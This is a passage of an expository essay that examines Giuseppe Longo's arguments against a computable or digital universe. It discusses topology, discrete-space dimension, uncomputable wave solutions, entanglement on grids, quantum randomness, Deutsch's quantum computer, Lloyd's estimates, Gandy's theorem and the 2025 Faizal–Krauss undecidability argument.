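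Longo's argument has another problem, because he states it for the computable real numbers, and there are only as many of these as there are whole numbers. In 1920 Wacław Sierpiński proved that every countable metric space without isolated points is topologically the same as the rational numbers. The computable reals and the set of pairs of them both fit this description, so there is a continuous map with a continuous inverse between the computable line and the computable plane. The proof that removes a point fails here because the computable line is already broken at every uncomputable number.

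Longo says only that no such map is both continuous and computable. Sierpiński's theorem does not refute this claim, but topology alone is not enough to prove it. One remedy is to require that, for any tolerance in the output, a single tolerance in the input works throughout a bounded region. If a map and its inverse both met this condition, one could extend them across the gaps to all the real numbers, where Brouwer's theorem rules them out. The condition is natural in physics, since experimenters want to know in advance how accurately they must measure.

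With this repair, Longo is right that no coding of space on a line preserves closeness. But a simulation does not need such a coding, because a Turing machine that simulates a fluid can store three coordinates for each point and calculate distances from them. Its one-dimensional tape slows the calculation but does not change the answer, so the bold physical thesis is unaffected.

### Dimension in a discrete space

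Longo writes that a cloud of isolated points has no dimension of its own. This is true, but the points in Wolfram's network model are connected, and one can measure distance by counting steps along the connections. Dimension is then the rate at which the number of points within a given distance grows as that distance increases. On a square grid, 221 points lie within 10 steps of a given point and 841 within 20. Doubling the distance multiplies the number by 3.8, close to the 4 expected in two dimensions. On a cubic grid the numbers are 1,561 and 11,521, a factor of 7.4, compared with the 8 expected in three dimensions. The two factors approach 4 and 8 as the distances increase.

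Dimension also affects what happens on a grid. George Pólya proved in 1921 that someone who wanders at random on an endless square grid will return to the starting point with probability 1. On a cubic grid the probability is about 34 per cent. Longo cites the spread of heat as a process that depends on dimension, and many such random walks together behave very much like spreading heat. The importance of dimension in physics is therefore not evidence that space is continuous.

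Longo raises a further objection in *Quantifying the World and Its Webs* (2019). The mathematician Bernhard Riemann observed in 1854 that one compares sizes in a discrete space by counting, so the space itself determines its distances. In a continuous space, something outside must determine them, and Einstein later identified this as gravitation. Longo infers that the distances in a discrete space "are fixed for good", which would rule out Einstein's changing curvature. That is true of a rigid grid, but the rules of Wolfram's model rewrite the connections between points, so the number of steps between two points can change. Riemann left open the possibility that space is discrete.

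One difficulty for the network model is that, in a regular network, the distance reached in a given number of steps depends on direction. On a square grid, ten steps along one axis end 10 units from the start, but five steps across and five up end only 7.1 units away. Real space has no such preferred directions, so a realistic network must be irregular enough to average them out. Wolfram also has to explain why the growth rate is so close to three everywhere we observe.

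### Rounded paths and exact paths

Longo also distrusts discrete models because rounding errors soon spoil a calculation of a chaotic process. Mathematicians can partly justify such calculations with a result called shadowing. In some chaotic systems, every path computed with small errors at each step stays close to an exact path throughout, usually one with a slightly different starting point. A simulated storm may therefore closely match a possible storm, though not the one the meteorologist wanted to follow. Longo stresses that, conversely, an exact path need not have a rounded path near it.

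Each step of the rule "double the number and drop the whole-number part" deletes the first binary digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. If a computer stores 53 of these digits, every path reaches 0 after at most 53 steps and stays there. Nearly all the exact paths wander forever, so no path on this computer stays near them.

However, a computer with 1,000 digits could follow an exact path for nearly 1,000 steps, and a Turing machine can always use more digits, so the failure comes from fixing the precision. If the paths in nature were discrete, shadowing would help a defender of digital physics to explain why continuous equations describe them so well. But the shadowing theorems apply only to systems with a special kind of instability, and Longo rightly calls them rarely applicable.

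### Computable equations without computable solutions

The equations of physics use computable operations, but their solutions can still be uncomputable. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved this for the wave equation in 1981. Consider a wave in three dimensions that starts at rest and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. Its initial height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a centre. At time 1, the height at the centre is

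f(1) + f′(1),

where f′ is the slope of f. The result depends on the slope because the ripples from all directions meet at one point.

A function can be computable even though its slope is not. Suppose all programs run in parallel, and let a(n) be the number of the nth program to halt. We can build f from infinitely many ripples, where the nth is at most 2⁻ⁿ high but has slope 2^(−a(n)) at distance 1. The first few ripples are enough to calculate f to any given precision, since the rest are too low to matter. But a program with a low number may halt very late, and its ripple then adds a lot to the slope. If we could calculate f′(1) to any precision, we could therefore work out when all the low-numbered programs that will ever halt have done so. No Turing machine can do that, so f′(1) is uncomputable, and so is the height of the wave at the centre, which depends on it.

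Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the later wave is computable from the earlier one if the program receives the slopes as well as the heights. An experimenter who controls only the earlier wave's height, to within a small error, leaves its slope undetermined, and therefore also what happens at the centre. Controlling the slope as well requires the experimenter to put in the uncomputable information at the start. They concluded that the example probably would not help build a wave computer more powerful than a Turing machine.

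*Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (Ziegler 2008) describes a cruder device with a similar problem, a solid comb with infinitely many shrinking teeth, in which tooth n is present only if program n halts. Classical mechanics allows such a comb because it treats solids as infinitely divisible, and someone could read off the answers with a small wedge. But nobody could make the comb without already knowing which programs halt. Ziegler proposes a separate Church–Turing thesis for each physical theory, each counting only the objects that someone could construct. The wave therefore does not refute the modest thesis. It would refute the bold one if it existed in nature, but real matter has no ripples much finer than atoms.

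Recent work on fluids concerns a different kind of limit. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of a fluid without viscosity, in a curved three-dimensional space, that can simulate a universal Turing machine. No program can therefore decide for every starting point whether a particle will ever enter a given region. In 2025 Miranda, Peralta-Salas and two colleagues found steady viscous flows that can also simulate a universal Turing machine, again in specially chosen spaces. *Topological Kleene Field Theories as a model of computation* (2025) proves that a smooth flow can simulate any computable function in a single pass from one boundary of a space to another, without repeated steps.

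These flows cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. A program can calculate where the particle is at any given time. Only the question about its whole future is undecidable, as it is for a computer that may run for ever. The flows show that a continuous process can compute in Turing's strict sense, but only under perfect conditions. Suppose the particle's position stores one tape symbol in each decimal digit. In a basin one metre wide, the tenth symbol depends on a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Any thermal disturbance would erase the rest of the tape, as Longo would expect.

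### Random constants and finite information

Longo also asks people who think the universe is a Turing machine whether the speed of light c, the gravitational constant G and Planck's constant h are computable numbers. In the interview with Calude, Longo sets h to 1 and argues that c and G are random with probability 1, because the numbers that aren't random have total length zero on the number line.

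But the numerical values of these constants depend on the units. The international system of units fixes c at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second and also gives h an exact decimal value, so both are rational numbers by definition. Physicists can also choose units of length, time and mass that make c, G and h all equal to 1. The question makes sense only for constants without units, such as the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137. Longo improves the list by adding this constant in the slides *The difference between generalization and conceptual transfer*.

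Even then, the probability of 1 assumes that the constant was drawn from a continuous range of values. The same reasoning would rule out an electric force that falls off with exactly the square of the distance, since the exponent 2 also has length zero on the real line. Experiments have found no departure from 2 to about one part in 10¹⁶. A defender of digital physics would expect a short program to generate the fine-structure constant. No measurement could settle the matter, because a measurement gives only an interval, and every interval contains both computable and random numbers. Longo treats the argument as a bet and as a game for God, and aims it at "believers in the absolute existence of the real numbers", but people who think the universe is a digital computer are not usually among them.

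Longo and Calude conjecture that random real numbers are the better way to understand events too small to observe. The Swiss physicist Nicolas Gisin also starts from the fact that nearly all real numbers have random digits, but he argues that physics should not use random real numbers, because a finite region of space cannot hold the infinite information in an endless string of random digits. In the alternative he developed with Flavio Del Santo, the early digits of a particle's position have definite values, while the later ones have only a tendency to become 0 or 1 and acquire values as time passes.

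This changes what chaos means. Under the doubling rule, the fiftieth binary digit of the starting number determines whether the number is above or below one half after 49 steps. If that digit has no value yet, the outcome is still open. Longo treats classical physics as deterministic though unpredictable, while Gisin holds that it can be indeterministic too. Both versions fit the same measurements, so accepting Gisin's depends on accepting his premise about information.

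That premise also matters for the physical Church–Turing thesis. In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, proved that any discrete, deterministic machine that obeys four principles computes only computable functions. Bournez traces the argument to two physical assumptions, that a finite region holds a finite amount of information and that information travels at a finite speed. Gandy excluded analog machines, but there is less reason to exclude them if Gisin is right that no physical quantity carries infinitely many digits. Chance would then be the only part of Gisin's classical world that a Turing machine could not reproduce. A program could list the possible values of the next digit, but it could not determine which one will occur.

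## Quantum physics and the computable universe

Early in the twentieth century, physicists found that atoms absorb and emit light only at certain energies. If energy comes in steps, space and time might too, which would make a digital computer look like a natural model of the world. Longo agrees that quantum physics began with this discovery, but denies that the theory divides space or time into steps.

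### What Planck's constant limits

Planck's constant h is about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This is a quantity of action, which is energy multiplied by time, and Longo describes h as a lower bound on measurements of action, not of length or duration. The bound applies to pairs of quantities. For example, the product of the uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum cannot fall below h/4π. This does not imply a smallest distance, because an experimenter can measure the position as precisely as they like if the momentum becomes correspondingly uncertain.

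Combining h with the speed of light and the gravitational constant gives a length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and a time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Many physicists expect present theories to fail at these scales. Longo replies that these scales don't divide space and time into "quantum boxes", and he is right, since a theory can fail at some scale without space and time being made of units that size.

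Energy is only sometimes discrete. An electron bound in a hydrogen atom can have only the energies −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a free electron can have any positive energy. Longo uses this contrast in his 2026 paper. The discrete levels come from confinement, much as the fixed ends of a guitar string limit it to certain notes. Physicists derive them from an equation that treats space as continuous.

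This does not show that space is continuous. In loop quantum gravity, one attempt to unify quantum theory with gravitation, areas and volumes can take only discrete values. Longo answers that such theories describe their discrete objects in abstract mathematical spaces, far removed from ordinary space and time, and that physicists still have to connect the two by measurement. His reply is fair, but it leaves open whether space is continuous.

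### Entanglement on a grid

Longo's other argument against discrete space is based on entanglement. The points of a discrete space are isolated from one another, so he thinks that everything measurable at one point would be separable from everything measurable at another. Entangled particles are not separable, so he concludes that a discrete space is the wrong model.

Two quantum bits, or qubits, are enough to test this. A qubit has a state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the numbers a and b are called amplitudes and the squares of their sizes give the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. Put one qubit on each of two separate sites of a grid, in the joint state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The results will be 00 or 11, each with probability one half. If each qubit had a state of its own, the joint state would be

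(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(c|0⟩ + d|1⟩) = ac|00⟩ + ad|01⟩ + bc|10⟩ + bd|11⟩.

The result 01 never occurs, so ad must be 0, which means a or d is 0. But then ac or bd is also 0, and 00 or 11 could never occur. The state therefore does not factor, even though the sites are isolated points. Entanglement depends on how the states of two systems combine, which is the same on a grid as in a continuum.

The argument would also count against the continuum, because any two points on a line lie in intervals that do not overlap. Longo knows this, since he and the physicist Thierry Paul attribute Einstein's rejection of entanglement to his belief that a *continuous* space must be separable. So entanglement is no reason to prefer a continuum to a grid.

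Entanglement is a serious problem for the cellular automata of Zuse and Fredkin. Longo contrasts entangled particles with two classical dice, which give independent results after they interact and separate. Classical objects can be correlated too, since someone who finds a left glove in one city knows that its partner in another city is a right glove. But in 1964 John Bell proved that entangled particles can be correlated in ways that no shared instructions could produce. Suppose two players who cannot communicate each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both received 1 and agree in all other cases. With any classical plan they win at most 75 per cent of the time, but with entangled qubits they can win about 85 per cent of the time.

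A grid of ordinary bits in which no influence travels faster than light cannot reproduce the correlations between entangled particles if the choice of measurements is independent of the particles. Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate who favours automaton models, rejects that independence. Wolfram suggested that entangled particles might stay linked in his network by connections that bypass ordinary space.

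A Turing machine that simulates entangled particles does not face this restriction, because it can store their joint state in one place. Describing n qubits can take 2ⁿ amplitudes, compared with 2n if none are entangled. Fifty qubits can take about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and 300 can take about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Nobody could build a memory large enough for 300, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape. Arrighi and Dowek (2011) point out in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* that one could simulate a quantum computer with pen and paper by multiplying matrices, though very inefficiently.

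### Random outcomes

Between measurements, amplitudes change deterministically according to Schrödinger's equation, and Longo accepts that this change is computable. Measurement introduces chance. For a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, a program can calculate that each result has probability one half, but not which one will occur.

Suppose a device repeats this measurement for ever. If the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, then with probability 1 no program generates the sequence, because there are vastly more sequences than programs. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) therefore say in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that if some physical systems can produce random digits without end, a Turing machine cannot calculate everything physical systems do.

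Calude, the physicist Karl Svozil and Alastair Abbott, whose doctoral thesis Calude and Longo supervised, wanted to replace "with probability 1" with certainty. They consider a quantum system with at least three distinguishable states, and a measurement whose result quantum theory leaves uncertain. They assume that any value the system has in advance agrees with the predictions of quantum theory and doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. Building on a 1967 theorem by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, they prove that the measured quantity then has no value in advance. They also assume that if a program could generate the whole sequence of results from repeated measurements, the quantity must have had a value before each one. It follows that no program generates the sequence. No program can even pick out infinitely many places in it and give the right result for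 all of them.

The assumption about programs is open to doubt. As with the pendulum, a program can exist even if no one can identify it. A truly random process could also produce only zeros forever, although the probability of this is zero.

Deterministic interpretations of quantum theory contradict the other premises. In David Bohm's 1952 version, particles always have exact positions, and a wave guides them. The result of a spin measurement depends on those positions and on the arrangement of the apparatus, so it can depend on what else the experimenter measures. Longo dismisses such hidden variables because they are non-local, meaning that one particle's motion can depend instantly on a distant one. That is a real drawback, but Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics for slow particles, so these experiments cannot refute it. If Bohm is right, quantum chance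 is another case of deterministic unpredictability. In Hugh Everett's interpretation, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the world. A program that calculated the whole state would leave nothing out, although observers in most branches would record sequences that no program generates.

Longo sides with Niels Bohr, for whom an individual result has no cause. He adds that everyone from Einstein to Heisenberg agrees that causality disappears from discrete descriptions of the world. The second claim is hard to accept, because in a cellular automaton such as rule 30 each row completely determines the next. The automaton has causes in the ordinary sense, even though it lacks the continuous symmetries that Longo associates with causes.

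Randomness is compatible with the modest thesis. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a Turing machine with a fair coin can reliably compute only the functions that an ordinary one can. A coin whose probability of heads was an uncomputable number would let the machine compute more, because it could estimate that number from repeated tosses.

### Deutsch's universal quantum computer

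Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, argued that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a classical system, because the system has a continuum of possible states and the machine has only as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers. Longo takes the same mismatch as a reason to keep computing and physics separate, but Deutsch responded to it by proposing a universal quantum computer.

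Deutsch's principle is that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system, which includes anything people can experiment on. A machine operates by finite means if at each step only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule has a finite description. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the outputs could statistically distinguish it from the original. Since Deutsch compares probabilities, Longo's objection that most physical processes define no function does not affect the principle. Deutsch himself says that quantum computers do not, in general, compute functions in the classical sense.

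His universal quantum computer has a finite processor and an endless row of qubits. He argued that, as far as physicists knew, it could perfectly simulate any real finite system and could simulate an ideally isolated one to any desired precision. Perfect simulation is a demanding standard, because even one particle on a line has infinitely many distinguishable states. Later versions of the claim usually require only simulation to any desired precision.

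A quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine. Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, therefore considers quantum computers compatible with the physical Church–Turing thesis, which he calls the default hypothesis in physics and computer science.

Deutsch also differs from Longo on why people can calculate at all. He argues that calculators and mental arithmetic work because the laws of physics happen to permit objects that behave like addition and multiplication. If the laws did not, addition would be an uncomputable function, which people could define but never carry out. This is compatible with Longo's history of the alphabet but fits less well with "Computing is not in the World", because no notation could make a machine add if matter did not behave in the right way.

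### Lloyd's count of operations

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates how much computing the universe could have done. He uses a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin that limits how fast a system can move between perfectly distinguishable states. The limit is 2E/πħ changes per second, where E is the system's energy above its lowest level and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd multiplies the density of the universe, about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, by the volume that light could have crossed in 10¹⁰ years. The resulting mass is equivalent to about 10⁶⁸ joules of energy, which allows some 10¹⁰² operations per second and roughly 10¹²⁰ since the big bang. By his deliberately high estimate, all human-made computers had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

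To estimate memory, he calculates the maximum number of distinguishable states that the same matter and energy could have, which corresponds to about 10⁹⁰ bits. Including gravity might raise this to 10¹²⁰ bits, but physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity to check it against.

Lloyd interprets these numbers in three ways. They are upper limits on how much all the matter in the universe could have computed, and lower limits on the size of a quantum computer that could simulate the universe. If one "chooses to regard the universe as performing a computation", they are also the size of that computation, in which the universe computes its own evolution. Lloyd calls this third interpretation "potentially more controversial".

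Longo needs to reject only the claim that the universe is a computer, and Lloyd's calculation gives that claim little support. The theorem behind the calculation sets a maximum rate at which a system can move between distinguishable states, but a system need not reach it. An atom that stays in a single energy level never moves to a distinguishable state, however high the level. The limits also apply to anything with energy, whether or not it computes. Lloyd's phrase "chooses to regard", like Wolfram's "can be viewed as", permits treating the universe as a computer but doesn't require it.

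Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, ask what hardware could run the universe's computation. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, was first played with counters on a Go board, and the counters had to exist before the game could start. If every particle is a pattern in a deeper computation, as Zuse thought, no known particle can serve as the hardware. Lloyd avoids this difficulty by taking particles as given and letting them register the bits, but then his computer is just the physical universe under another description.

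### From finite information to computability

Gandy's theorem gives a reason why nature might be computable without assuming that it is a computer. The theorem assumes finite information density and limited speed. Arrighi and Dowek's version also assumes that the laws are the same everywhere and at all times, and that everything outside some finite region is inert at the start.

Such a world can be divided into equal cubes, each with the same finite list of possible states. Over a short enough time, a cube's next state depends only on nearby cubes, so one finite table gives the next state of every cube. A program can apply the table throughout the active region, which remains finite, and repeat this for any number of steps.

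Arrighi and Dowek show that each condition is necessary. If the laws varied from place to place, for example, the nth cube might reverse its bit only if the nth program halts, and someone could read off which programs halt. Copeland and colleagues describe another exception. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer who enters a rotating black hole can receive signals from the entire endless future of a computer left outside. If the computer signals when a program halts, an observer who receives no signal knows that the program never halts. Gandy's proof does not cover this case because it derives each state from the one before, and an endless computation has no last state from which to derive the observer's final state. Physicists dispute whether such a machine is possible.

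Quantum theory contradicts Gandy's assumption of finitely many states, since even one qubit has infinitely many. Arrighi and Dowek assume instead that measuring a finite region can give only finitely many results. They also restrict amplitudes to numbers a program can handle exactly, and require the system's evolution to be unitary, which means it is reversible and keeps the total probability at 1.

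Entanglement makes the proof harder. The states of two regions may not determine their joint state, so a table for single cubes is not enough. Arrighi had proved with Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner that any unitary evolution with a limited speed of influence consists of local operations. A program can carry out these operations one at a time, so the whole quantum state at each step is computable. This world has discrete space, entanglement and computable laws, a combination that Longo's argument from separability was meant to rule out. The proof doesn't show that our world is like this, and Arrighi and Dowek themselves ask whether finite information density is compatible with modern physics, and whether space can be divided up without creating preferred directions.

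Quantum theory alone does not guarantee computability. Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that the theory's general rules allow an operation that flips a qubit exactly when a given program halts. The operation is unitary, so only further conditions, such as limits on locality and information, can exclude it.

### Longo's arguments and the quantum computer

Much of what Longo says about computers does not apply to quantum computers. Nobody has exact access to a quantum computer's data, because a measurement reveals only one result and usually disturbs the amplitudes. Two runs from the same starting state may end differently, so an interrogator who asked for a second run could not rely on exact repetition to identify the computer. A quantum computer's amplitudes also vary continuously, so it is not a discrete-state machine in Longo's sense.

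Longo's argument from chaos does not apply directly to quantum systems either. Unitary evolution preserves the overlap between two states, so a small error in the starting amplitudes stays the same size instead of growing exponentially. Errors from imperfect operations still accumulate, and engineers have to correct them.

Longo's point about digital inputs and outputs does apply to quantum computers, because programmers give them a string of symbols and read another string at the end. His objection to treating a simulation of a system as proof that the system itself computes applies equally whether the simulator uses bits or qubits.

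Longo welcomes quantum computing. In his interview in *The Human Face of Computing*, he says that entanglement motivates it and asks whether people aren't a little tired of the "Discrete Data Types Machine".

### The 2025 argument from undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) that the universe cannot be a simulation, a conclusion that sounds like Longo's. They suppose that physicists could state a theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. Gödel's theorem implies that any such theory, if it is consistent and includes arithmetic, cannot prove some true statements. They identify some of these truths with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. A simulation follows an algorithm, so they conclude that it would omit such facts.

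Gödel's theorem shows that some statements about whole numbers are unprovable, but the paper does not derive any fact about a black hole from it. The paper also misstates a theorem of Chaitin's. Chaitin proved that a theory cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, but the paper takes the theorem to say that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. A theory can easily prove that a long random number equals itself, and that sentence is at least about as complex as the number.

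A more basic objection, from Redden's *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), is that running a set of rules does not require proving everything about the result. No program can decide for every pattern in the Game of Life whether it will eventually settle down, but any computer can run the game step by step. If Faizal and colleagues' argument were sound, it would seem to show that nobody can simulate the Game of Life.

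The same distinction applies to their examples from physics. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no program can decide, for every possible quantum material, whether it has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. Copeland and colleagues use the name "super-bold" for the thesis that a Turing machine can answer every such question about a physical system. The 2015 proof counts against that thesis, but a Turing machine might still simulate each material's behaviour to any desired precision.

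Redden says that a case against simulation would need a natural process that does something no Turing machine can. Ord describes one possibility, a system that switches between two states after waiting times that grow faster than the busy beaver function. This function gives the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape and halts at all. For five states the maximum is 47,176,870, and the function eventually outgrows every computable function. Waiting times that grew even faster would reveal which programs halt, but nobody has found a system that has them.

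Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, was more favourable and called the work important, though Khan had written earlier papers on the subject with two of its authors. In their *Reply* to Khan (2026), Faizal and colleagues say that their claim is about reality, not human minds, and that reality either contains non-algorithmic truths or is inconsistent. But a universe that ran the Game of Life would be consistent, and no theory with a finite list of axioms could prove every truth about its future.

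In the reply, they call computation "an intrinsic aspect of reality itself" and say that reality also contains truths that no algorithm can reach. Longo, by contrast, puts neither computation nor incomputability in nature. He locates unpredictability in the relation between equations and measurements. When a formal theory proves incomplete, he thinks scientists should invent new principles. He does not suppose that nature already contains the missing proofs.
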